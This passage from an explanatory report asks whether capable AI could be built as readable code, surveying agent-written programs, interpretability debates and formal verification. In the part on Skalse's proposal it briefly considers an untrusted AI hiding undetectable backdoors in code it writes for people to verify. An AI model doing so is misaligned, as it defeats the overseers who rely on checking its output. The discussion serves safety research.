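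Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, tested AI agents against 1,920 archived programs that people had written for 12 games in the Tsinghua University Agent Competition. Each agent had a limited number of matches in which to improve its program. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six games, and no agent came first in the other six.

The agents did better when the rules were simpler. At least one agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest descriptions, but in only one of the six with the longest. Yang and colleagues also trace how GLM-5.3, a weaker model, rose from 41st to second in the game Dorado. Its biggest improvement, from 14th to third, came from spending upgrades on two heroes instead of spreading them out. Many later edits made the program worse, so the agent had to go back to its best version. No network trained by reinforcement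 learning took part in the contest, so the results show only that agents can sometimes write better game programs than people.

### Can the programs recognise images?

Weng could not imagine an agent solving ImageNet, the photograph-recognition contest, with Python code and no neural network. Weng therefore expects hybrids, with small networks for perception and explicit code for recent experience, rules and safety limits. Two experiments come close to testing whether an agent could solve ImageNet with code alone.

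The first, *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025), used language models to write features as code and a standard procedure to combine them in decision trees. A chess tree that reads the board one square at a time works badly, because it may never check the square with the queen. With a single useful feature, the difference in material, even a very small tree makes reasonable predictions. The method therefore avoids the main weakness of the tree-learning programs discussed earlier, which could test only raw inputs.

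One version of the method finds the branch of the tree that causes the most errors and prompts the language model for features that might separate the examples there. It keeps the most useful feature and repeats. The resulting programs could be large, with up to 50,000 lines of feature code for chess.

Poesia and Sampaio tested their methods on two collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They report accuracy comparable to neural networks, although they gave the language model only the names of the categories, not the training images. But these images are much easier to classify than ordinary photographs. Each shows one centred object on a plain background and has 784 pixels, while the 4K photograph of palm trees has more than eight million.

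The second experiment used real medical images. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, asked coding agents to write programs that outline regions such as blood vessels, heart chambers and tumours. They measured accuracy with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (predicted area + correct area)

If the predicted and correct regions each cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the score is 160/200 = 0.8.

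In one condition, the agents could use only classical methods, not neural networks. In another, they could write code that trained a network from scratch. The agents worked on an ordinary processor and had up to four hours for classical methods and eight for networks. The researchers compared the agents' programs with nnU-Net, a specialised system the researchers had trained on a graphics processor. The table gives average scores for the agents' best programs.

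| Tasks | Classical code | Networks trained by the agents | nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with flat images | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| Four with 3D scans | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.779 |

Classical code reached 82% of nnU-Net's score on 2D images and 88% on 3D scans. On the 3D scans it beat the agents' own networks, probably because eight hours on an ordinary processor is too little time to train a good 3D network.

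Some large gaps don't show in the averages. Classical code scored 0.749 on ultrasound images of fetal hearts, where nnU-Net scored 0.719, but only 0.483 on ultrasound images of masses inside the heart, where nnU-Net scored 0.804. Cao and colleagues define the classical condition only by the absence of neural networks, so the programs may include other models fitted to the labelled images, such as decision trees, as well as rules that an agent chose.

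Cao and colleagues also let agents revise the outlines for individual test images and told them the true Dice score after each attempt. Most of the starting programs in this test used only classical methods, yet the average score rose from 0.659 to 0.790, above nnU-Net's 0.765 on the same images. But this is poor evidence for code without networks, because the agent revising each outline is a neural network and calculating the true score requires the correct outline. When agents had to judge their revisions by eye, they thought 91% were improvements, but only 50% were. As in Craftax, the agents could make useful changes but needed reliable feedback to know which to keep.

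Outlining a tumour in a scan is also easier in one respect than counting palm trees, because the program can be written for a known kind of object and for images whose appearance is roughly predictable. ImageNet covers far more kinds of object, in photographs taken anywhere. Nobody seems to have published an ImageNet test of agent-written code that uses no neural network, so Weng's doubt has not been refuted. The medical results do make it less obvious that explicit code must fail at vision.

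### The agent is itself a trained network

The main objection to all these experiments is that language models wrote the programs, and those models were trained by gradient descent. The agents avoided training a new network for each task, but they relied on an earlier and much larger training run.

This objection matters less to someone who wants a readable system to use. The Breakout program runs without a language model, and a reader can inspect every rule. Whether anyone can trust such code without trusting its author is a separate question. Such programs are still poor evidence that people could have built capable AI without neural networks, as discussed earlier.

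The objection also affects the comparisons of speed. PPO starts each Atari game with random weights, while GPT-5.4 had probably already read a great deal about Atari games. The agents in the fluid experiments could likewise draw on whatever they had learned about physics. Earlier human designers had a similar advantage over reinforcement learning. A fairer test would compare the coding agent with a network that had also had broad training before starting the task.

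Hidden parity problems show how much this background can matter. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), language models proposed programs to explain labelled lists of 100 bits. GPT-5 with programming tools found programs that were 100% accurate on parities of three and ten hidden bits, while most of the trained networks scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model presumably recognised that the answer might be a parity, then used an algebraic method like the elimination described earlier. Without tools, it also scored about 50%, so it needed to run calculations as well as know which ones might work. On a task based on a cryptographic function, it did no better than guessing even with tools.

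Chirra and colleagues checked whether their agents had simply memorised solutions. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked layouts or describe their difficulties, yet its programs beat every trained method with unfamiliar partners. The agents also did well on two new layouts. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but general knowledge about cooking games and teamwork may still have helped. Similar training may also have led separate agents to choose compatible habits, which would especially help in a test of cooperation.

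One response is to divide the cost of training the agent among all its uses. If training an agent costs $1 billion and it writes 100 million programs, each program's share is $10. The price customers pay for the agent presumably already includes part of the training cost.

Even when the cost is shared, these programs still depend on a trained network to write them. The experiments produced readable programs that replace small, specialised networks, but none that could do the coding agent's own job. Such a program would need to follow instructions in ordinary language, draw on broad knowledge of the world and write software, and so far only trained networks can do all of this well.

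### Experience, computation and running cost

Agents generally did better than reinforcement learning when experience was limited. On Atari they were ahead at one million steps, and in the fluid experiments they usually improved sooner and matched or beat the trained policy on ten of the 13 tasks with the same budget. Reinforcement learning did better when experience was plentiful, as at ten million Atari steps and in Hanabi, where networks can practise for billions of steps. This roughly matches the prediction in the forum reply about planets.

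However, an agent can need far more computation, because it runs a large language model. For the falling-film task, Codex read 244,000 new tokens and wrote 74,000. It also reread about 21 million stored tokens, which takes less computation per token. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, with two operations per weight, processing the new tokens alone would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Training a small policy network with 10,000 weights on 200,000 steps, using each step ten times, would take around 10¹¹. Under these assumptions, the agent needs about half a million times as much computation, excluding the simulation.

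This still costs little money. Codex cost $13.95 for the falling film and $11.90 on average for the tasks Garnier and colleagues priced. The agent's extra computation may be a small part of the total when each simulation is slow, but training a small network may cost less than using an agent when the simulator is fast, as in many simple games.

Building the medical image programs was also quick. The median time was 1.8 hours for classical code and 5.8 hours for the agents' networks, both on an ordinary processor, while training nnU-Net took a median of 18.9 hours on a graphics processor. A session with Claude cost about $2.70. But the classical code was less accurate, so part of the saving came from accepting a worse result.

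Finished programs usually need very little computation to run. An optimised version of the Craftax program takes about 9.4 millionths of a second per decision, so it can make all 100,000 decisions in a full-length game in about a second. The programs in *AutoHarness* cost almost nothing to run, while the tests with GPT-5.2 cost about $640 for 240 games, or $2.67 per game. A small trained network would also need little computation, so the largest savings come from replacing a language model that generates reasoning for every move. Some explicit programs also need a lot of computation, such as the Ant controller, which simulates hundreds of steps before each movement.

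## Whether the resulting system could be read and checked

Anyone can read the controller for the turbulent channel in a minute. The chess programs that Poesia and Sampaio's method produced had up to 50,000 lines of feature code, which might take a few weeks to read. A program that could do a chatbot's job would be far longer. People who had accepted years of delay to get it would still want to be able to read it, and to be sure that the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

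### What the labels do

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argues that explicit models look readable mainly because of their labels. His example is a diagram of causes and effects. The season affects how often it rains and how often someone runs the sprinkler, and either one can wet the sidewalk and make it slippery.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the sprinkler ran today and, independently, a 20% chance that it rained. Either one always wets the sidewalk, so the chance of a wet sidewalk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the sidewalk is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.2/0.44, or 45%. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler already explains the water. A program can do these calculations, and every step agrees with common sense.

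The same diagram could describe sleep. The season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, both of which affect how well someone sleeps, and sleep affects the next day's work. With the same numbers, the program would calculate a 45% chance that someone who slept well had exercised. If we replaced the labels with random strings, it would still calculate 45%, but a reader wouldn't know what the number described.

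A label can be wrong without changing how the program behaves. A variable called "rain" might get its value from a roof sensor that also gets wet when someone washes the windows. To find out what the variable tracks, researchers would have to compare its values with what happens in the world, just as they would for a network unit that seems to respond to trees. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that networks have no labels, because without them nobody wrongly thinks they understand a network.

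This argument matters most for programs that work from pixels or other sensor readings. A chess program's test for doubled pawns uses exact facts about the board, so anyone can check the label against the code. A hand-written ear detector might have clear code and still respond to folded napkins, which its designer would discover only by testing it on pictures.

One commenter replied that labels do mean something when a designer chooses the meaning first and then builds the part to fit. This is equally true of a network with hand-set weights, so what matters is whether a person designed the part or training produced it. Another commenter pointed out that an explicit diagram comes with a known procedure for drawing conclusions. Researchers would consider it great progress to discover that a network was doing probability calculations on a huge diagram, even if they couldn't yet read the diagram.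 Someone who builds the diagram directly knows from the start that the system works this way.

### The tire dilemma

Writing a billion labels at ten seconds each would also take about 1,400 person-years, and a program that learned its own variables wouldn't come with labels.

In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked where a human-written general AI would keep facts such as "tires are usually black". If they are in the source code, the code will be enormous, because there are many kinds of tire, some aren't black, and black ones don't look black when muddy. Byrnes's cautionary example was Cyc, which has tens of millions of entries. If the facts aren't in the source code, the code must define a learning algorithm that finds them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, and nobody can read what GPT-3 learned.

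Storing the facts in a different form doesn't obviously make them easier to read. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. If it were an unlabelled causal diagram with 175 billion arrows, a reader could learn that node 484,280,985 affects node 687,664,334 with a strength of 0.034, but that wouldn't help them understand the model. A much smaller model couldn't hold enough knowledge. Byrnes notes that an average adult knows 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine to represent each word and everything the person knows about it.

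1a3orn had similarly predicted in 2023 that any model as good as a transformer at predicting text would also be hard to interpret. The dilemma gives a reason to expect this, since predicting text well requires knowledge of tires, manners and mathematics, which any system must store somehow.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes agreed that a probabilistic model with five unlabelled numbers is clearly easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000 for the same job. But Byrnes argued that if one model has a trillion numbers and the other a quadrillion, nobody can read either.

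In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a probabilistic programming researcher offered three counterexamples: the Unity game engine, the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz, and Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image. Each is a large, explicit model of part of the world. There may be no one who fully understands any of them, but the researcher considers them far more readable than trained networks, and they are clearly useful. Byrnes agreed that readable models can be useful but doubted that one could be enough for general AI.

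People wrote these programs for subjects they already understood fairly well, such as optics, where a few laws cover very many cases. RenderMan can calculate how light reflects from a tire, but an artist has to choose the tire's colour. The facts in Byrnes's dilemma are more like the artist's choices than the laws of optics. Some of the knowledge a general AI needs may not have names. Byrnes asked how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions that the physicist Ed Witten uses when thinking about mathematics.

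### Restricting how the system is built

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, answered Byrnes with a rule from computer security. People who want a complex system to be secure limit the methods they use to build it, rather than trying to secure it afterwards. Proving that a program is secure can be quite easy if its author used a suitable language and sensible patterns, but it is usually very hard for a compiled program from the internet. Leahy thought there were probably methods that reliably produce safe AI, but was much more doubtful that anyone could prove that a system made of 175 billion trained numbers is safe.

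A designer can guarantee that a program always stops, without a separate proof for each program, by using a language in which the number of rounds in every loop must be set before the loop starts. Most languages also allow loops that run until some condition is true, and these can be very hard to analyse. Leahy's example was the Collatz procedure, which halves an even number, triples an odd one and adds 1, and repeats until it gets to 1. Starting from 7, it takes 16 steps. When Leahy wrote, nobody had proved that every starting number gets to 1. A method that generates programs freely could produce a loop like this by accident.

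Another commenter thought this was a poor example, because mathematicians have proved a lot about the Collatz procedure and computers had checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, which covers any number that fits in the usual 64 bits. Byrnes agreed that Leahy's wording was sloppy but thought the point was right, and suggested backdoors as a better example. A programmer can easily avoid writing a backdoor but would find it hard to rule one out in somebody else's compiled program.

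Restrictions also exclude some useful programs, and Leahy didn't describe a method that would produce a capable AI within them. The sparse transformers described earlier give some idea of how much computation restrictions might add, since limiting their connections meant they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much. Their weights still came from gradient descent.

### A readable core with a large world-model

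Perhaps people need to read only the system's rules and goals, not everything it knows. Several people who replied to Byrnes described a design that separates the AI's beliefs from its goals. One module uses a known rule to update beliefs from sensor readings. Another chooses actions, and an explicit formula scores the outcomes. The beliefs might fill a billion entries, but the rules and the formula could be short enough for people to prove theorems about them.

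The difficulty is that the formula has to refer to concepts in the world-model. If the goal is to keep people healthy, the designer has to find "people" and "healthy" there and check that they mean the right things. The AI's concept of health might match ours in ordinary cases but differ badly in extreme ones, which a capable AI might bring about.

A readable goal can also lead to strange behaviour if the system's beliefs are strange. One commenter imagined an AI that wants to make paperclips and comes to believe it is living in a simulation whose makers will produce real paperclips if it does some unrelated thing. The AI would then do that thing, which nobody could have predicted from its goal alone.

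Unlike this design, present-day language models mix knowledge and decision-making in the same weights. One commenter argued that the decision-making gets harder to separate as the models get larger. A designer would have to build a different kind of system, or hope that interpretability researchers find a similar division inside a trained network and can replace the part that sets its goals.

### Learning a symbolic world-model

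Thane Ruthenis proposed in a 2025 research agenda to make the world-model readable. An algorithm would learn the model, so nobody would have to enter facts by hand, but it would be written in a symbolic language. Ruthenis wants it to contain enough knowledge to help with very hard problems, such as how to enhance human intelligence or fully interpret a neural network. Reading it would be like finding one's way around a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is difficult but something people know how to do. The model would also be organized in a hierarchy so that readers could find the relevant part quickly.

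A hierarchy can make a very large model manageable. If every heading leads to ten more specific ones, a reader can find any of a billion entries with nine choices. A hierarchy works best when a reader can understand each entry without reading many others. But predicting what the whole system will do may require knowing how thousands of entries combine.

Ruthenis plans to let a learning algorithm find the facts while trying to control the form in which it stores them. Nobody has yet shown that this works for general knowledge. A critic argued that the plan can't succeed, because a theorem shows that more capable predictors have to be more complicated.

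### What Legg's theorem shows

The theorem comes from Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence, K(ω), is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that takes the bits so far and always gives a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Its own complexity, K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that for every n:

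if p can learn every sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. To learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, a predictor must be about a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes. Legg also showed that a million bits plus about 41 more and another constant is enough.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by making each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The program for such a sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines that reverse its guesses, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore be at least about n bits long, or it would fail on a sequence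 it is supposed to learn.

One critic of readable AI summarised this as meaning that a program can predict complex sequences only by being that complex itself, which is false for many single sequences. Legg points out that a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever. However, Legg also proved that for every n, there is a single sequence that no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn.

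Long predictors are necessary only for sequences that nobody could compute in practice. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence generated by a program that, after some point, writes the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. For the 100th bit, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

Nobody could run this short predictor either. After seeing n bits, it tries every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. With only 30 bits, that is up to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ steps, which would take 146 years at a billion steps per second. Practical predictors need shortcuts, which may well take a lot of code, but Legg's theorem doesn't prove that they do. Legg notes that similar results hold for measures of complexity that include running time, but under such a measure a predictor can count as complex because it is slow, even if its code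 is short.

The theorem also concerns the learner, not what it has learned. Legg's predictor receives the whole past of the sequence each time it makes a guess, and this input doesn't count towards its length. In GPT-3, the predictor corresponds to the training code, which people can read, and the past sequence corresponds to the training text. The weights, which people can't read, correspond to something the predictor computes before it guesses, and the theorem sets no minimum size for them. A system that stores a billion unrelated facts must be large, but that is clear without the theorem.

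Ruthenis accepts that a powerful model has to be large but argues that it doesn't have to be a mess. Wikipedia, for example, is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they look up only what they want. The theorem also applies to both trained networks and hand-written programs, so it can't show that one would be more readable than the other. It supports the weaker claim that no short and elegant program can learn every pattern, however much data and time it has.

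Legg also proved that every consistent formal system able to express these ideas has a complexity limit. For any complexity above that limit, nobody can use the system to prove that a predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even if it does. Legg estimates the limit at only about 1,000 bits. This rules out a mathematical guarantee of extreme predictive ability, but someone could still prove that the same program never crashes or never connects to the internet.

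### Code from an author nobody trusts

Joar Skalse proposed using an unreadable AI to write a readable one. A trained network would write the program, and people would verify the program before anyone relied on its answers. In the same way, people can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, because they can check the steps. Someone who isn't good at chess can't check a move this way and has to trust the player, but they could examine a readable chess program if the player supplied one.

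Skalse's example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't test every question a patient might ask. They could instead have the model write an expert system, a program that applies explicit medical rules. If the program can only recommend what is in a table of 400 treatments, and homeopathy isn't in the table, it won't recommend homeopathy whatever the patient asks.

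Nobody knows whether a readable program could do a more open-ended job, such as running a company. Skalse argues that if no such program exists, interpretability research can't fully succeed on a network that does the job either. One commenter thought Skalse's approach should be easier than translating a finished network, because someone writing a new program can choose a readable structure. For chess, the commenter suggested having language models write 1,000 functions that detect features of a position and feeding the results to a network. The network could then be smaller, leaving researchers less to interpret.

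One objector said that only a general AI could write a general AI as readable code. Skalse agreed, but said the purpose was to get a second AI that people could trust without having to interpret the first, not to avoid building the first. The objector then asked how anyone would know that the first AI was safe. Skalse answered that they wouldn't need to know if they could check the code it wrote, but conceded that in practice it must at least be willing to write code without hiding backdoors that people can't detect.

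Skalse expected this to be much easier than making an independent agent safe, because writing software is a limited task that doesn't require a system to have lasting goals. That distinction has become less clear. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, to write a single proof. Such work requires a model to keep to a plan for days, though that is still far from having permanent goals.

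Another commenter doubted that the programs would work well, because difficult tasks have many special cases. A program for judging the mood of a text, for example, would become a mass of improvised rules. People could see why it failed, but it might fail more often than a network trained for the job. Skalse had no counterexample but thought the main problem with rule-based systems was the labour of building them, which language models could supply by doing 1,000 years of work in a weekend. At 2,000 working hours a year, that would take about 42,000 copies working at human speed. Skalse would also accept somewhat worse performance if the system were transparent.

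A further problem is that a very strong chess program may need features that look arbitrary, and the only reason to include them is that they correlate with winning. Skalse thought this was acceptable if people can understand the rule itself. For example, "When solving a maze, try starting from the end" is good advice even if nobody can say exactly why. The commenter mostly agreed, and added that for safety a reader may only need to see that a rule does nothing harmful.

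How easily a reader can check such rules depends heavily on how they combine. In a sum of 1,000 features, each feature always adds the same amount to the total, so a reader can check each one separately. If the effect of one rule depends on which others apply, the program can behave in ways a reader would not expect from any single rule.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

People can also verify that a program has a certain property without reading the program, if someone has proved it mathematically. A proof checker is a fairly small program that examines every step of a proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Skalse's proposal needs this kind of independent check. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not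 Verifiable*, thinks that AI has brought such proofs into the mainstream within a year.

Some of the largest proofs so far are in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and the company Theorem started with 123 open-source libraries for which programmers had already written fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a general statement of roughly this form:

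for every input of up to 64 MB, the program finishes normally

Claude then had to prove it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that finishing normally rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, while Keles puts them at a billion. OpenNET also reports that a compiled program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in a widely used library that let certain inputs write past the end of a memory buffer.

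Some of the proofs showed more than that a program wouldn't crash. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior. That description could itself be wrong, so it was worth comparing the interpreter with the standard version of Python on 1.7 million random programs, as OpenNET reports. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

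Coding agents can also write new code together with its proof. One agent produced a verified interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of a simple processor within 30 minutes, with no human help after receiving the requirements.

Such proofs don't have to be readable. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic. At five seconds a line, a person would need about nine working years to read it. But a reader who trusts the proof checker only has to check that the final statement, one line plus the definitions it uses, is really Fermat's theorem. A program too large to read could still be trusted to have any property that someone had proved about it.

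The reader also has to trust the mathematical model of the machine. Anthropic's proofs cover a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux and, as OpenNET notes, leave out problems caused by several threads running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete program on x86, a more common type of processor. Both projects work on the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result. But Keles notes that bugs have turned up in the two best-known examples of verified software, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, despite years of expert review.

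A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break unwritten rules about how a program should behave. For example, a shop's website might let customers use the same voucher twice. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs because nothing visibly fails. Someone has to write down the rule before anyone can prove that the program follows it.

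### Why "recognises a tire" has no specification

A specification is the exact statement that a proof has to establish. For a sorting program such as QuickSort, it can be very short:

1. Every item in the output is at least as large as the one before it.
2. The output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

These conditions define sorting completely without describing how to sort. A programmer can check them against the ordinary meaning of "sorted" in a minute, however complicated the sorting program is.

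The corresponding statement for a tire recogniser would be that, for every possible picture, the program outputs "yes" if and only if the picture shows a tire. To prove this, someone must first define "shows a tire" in terms of brightness values. The definition has to include worn tires, muddy tires, tires in shadow and tires half hidden behind a fence, and exclude black rubber rings and doughnuts. Such a definition would already be a tire recogniser, and nobody would have proved that it was right. The specification would be at least as hard to write as the program, whereas for sorting it is much simpler.

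Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe the same shift in ordinary software in *The proof is in the spec*. Language models have made proofs easy to write, so the hard part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, because engineers can define its job exactly, and a user interface to the seat, because no formula defines what makes it right. Keles would therefore like people to stop calling software "formally verified" and always name the verified property.

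A developer could write a partial specification for tires in a few ways. One is to require the program to agree with 10,000 labelled photographs. The developer can check this by running the program, but the result guarantees nothing about photographs outside that set. Another is to build a 3D model of a tire and require the program to recognise every image that a renderer could produce from it, at any angle and in any light. Someone might be able to prove that the program meets this requirement, but the guarantee would apply to real tires only as far as they look like the model.

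Many other properties of a tire recogniser have exact definitions. Its designer could try to prove that it always answers within a tenth of a second, never connects to the internet, and never changes its answer when every pixel gets 1% brighter. Such proofs are also possible for trained networks, at least small ones. For instance, a reader who doesn't know what the units mean can still use the earlier table for the three-unit network to check that its output never exceeds 0.75, because each of the seven formulas is at most 0.75 in its own region.

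A rule that a medical program must never recommend homeopathy is easy to verify because it concerns only the program's own list of treatments. It is harder to verify that the program recommends the right treatment, because that depends on patients and diseases, which nobody has defined mathematically. A general AI would have rules of both kinds. A designer could specify exactly that it must never send a message without a code from a named supervisor. "Never mislead the supervisor" has no such exact definition, so people would have to judge whether the AI follows it by reading the program and testing how it behaves.

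## Estimates of how much slower hand design would be

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long it would take to build the equivalent of a modern chatbot by hand. But researchers have estimated how much computation a brain does, how much a network's weights can store, and how fast hand-designed algorithms improve. The ratios below are this report's own rough calculations, which combine those estimates with stated assumptions. Changing one assumption can easily change a result tenfold.

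### Computation in people's heads

The original objector on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argued that a designer who understands a subject should need far fewer steps than training does. Testing this requires counting all the computation in the designer's brain, including unconscious computation.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses four methods to estimate the answer, one of which is to count signals between brain cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOPs) to imitate each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second is enough, given the right software, and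 puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues for a lower figure, with 10¹⁴ as a conservative upper limit. A commenter accepted the count of signals but objected that the signals are very sparse and that graphics processors run such circuits quite differently from brains.

A person-year of 2,000 hours is 7.2 million seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, a person-year is 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so Cyc's 2,000 person-years are about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

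On the other side of the comparison is the computation that trains a network. Many developers keep this figure secret. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the research nonprofit Epoch AI then estimates it, for example from the chips a developer used. Another way is to count operations. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass about four. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about:

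6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs

Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶. The last column of the table shows how many person-years of thought would involve the same amount of computation.

| Brain's FLOPs per second | Cyc's 2,000 person-years | Person-years equal to training GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
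| 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 13 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 130,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 |
| 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 0.13 (about six and a half weeks) |

If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, the middle estimate, Cyc took about a 65th of the computation that went into GPT-6 Astra. But Cyc can do far less than GPT-6 Astra, so this doesn't show that design needs fewer steps. GPT-3 is closer to Cyc in ability, and Cyc's staff did about 45 times as much computation as GPT-3's training run. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOPs per second, they did less than half as much as that run. So we can't settle the objector's claim from Cyc's record, though it is certainly true of clean parity problems.

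Other leading models may have taken much less compute to train than Astra. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, some considerably less. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. One reply pointed out that the largest Claude models may have taken more, since McCandlish said only "most". 10²⁶ FLOPs is equivalent to about 14,000 person-years, or seven Cycs.

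The comparison also leaves out the designers' education. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day does about 4 × 10²³ FLOPs of thinking by the age of 20. For 50 employees, that is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than all the work they did on Cyc. Training figures are incomplete too, because they leave out the failed runs before the one that produced the model.

Any such ratio will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues for two more years, the table's estimate of 130,000 person-years will rise to more than three million.

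### Information in the weights

Another approach is to estimate how much information a designer would have to write down. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. The researchers knew exactly how much information the personal details contained because the details were random. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes about 16 bits (2¹⁶ is 65,536). The birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun brought the total to about 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name.

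The networks stored about two bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times. Rounding each weight to eight binary digits didn't reduce the capacity, but rounding to four cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. The networks could also answer questions about the people, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

Later measurements vary with the method. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of digits in each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports just under 0.8 bits per weight for networks that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of extra weights attached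 to an existing model, one of which stored at least two bits per weight. Two bits per weight is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the figure for a commercial chatbot could be half or double that.

A network with a trillion weights would then hold two trillion bits. Suppose a programmer finishes 100 lines of code a day and each line contains 100 bits of information, for a total of 10,000 bits. Cyc's average of about 60 entries a day would come to 6,000 bits at the same 100 bits each, so the assumption isn't wildly off. With 250 working days in a year:

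2 trillion bits ÷ 10,000 bits a day ÷ 250 days = 800,000 person-years

A total of 800,000 person-years would be 400 times the labour that went into Cyc. At Cyc's cost of about $100,000 per person-year, it would come to $80 billion. A staff of 100,000 could finish in eight years if the work divided perfectly. A team that couldn't usefully grow beyond 50 people, as happened at Cyc, would need 16,000 years.

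Suppose a company with 2,500 employees takes two years to produce the trained network. That is 5,000 person-years, so hand design would take 160 times as much labour. This ratio leaves out the labour of everyone who wrote the text that the network learned from, but the programmers could read that text too.

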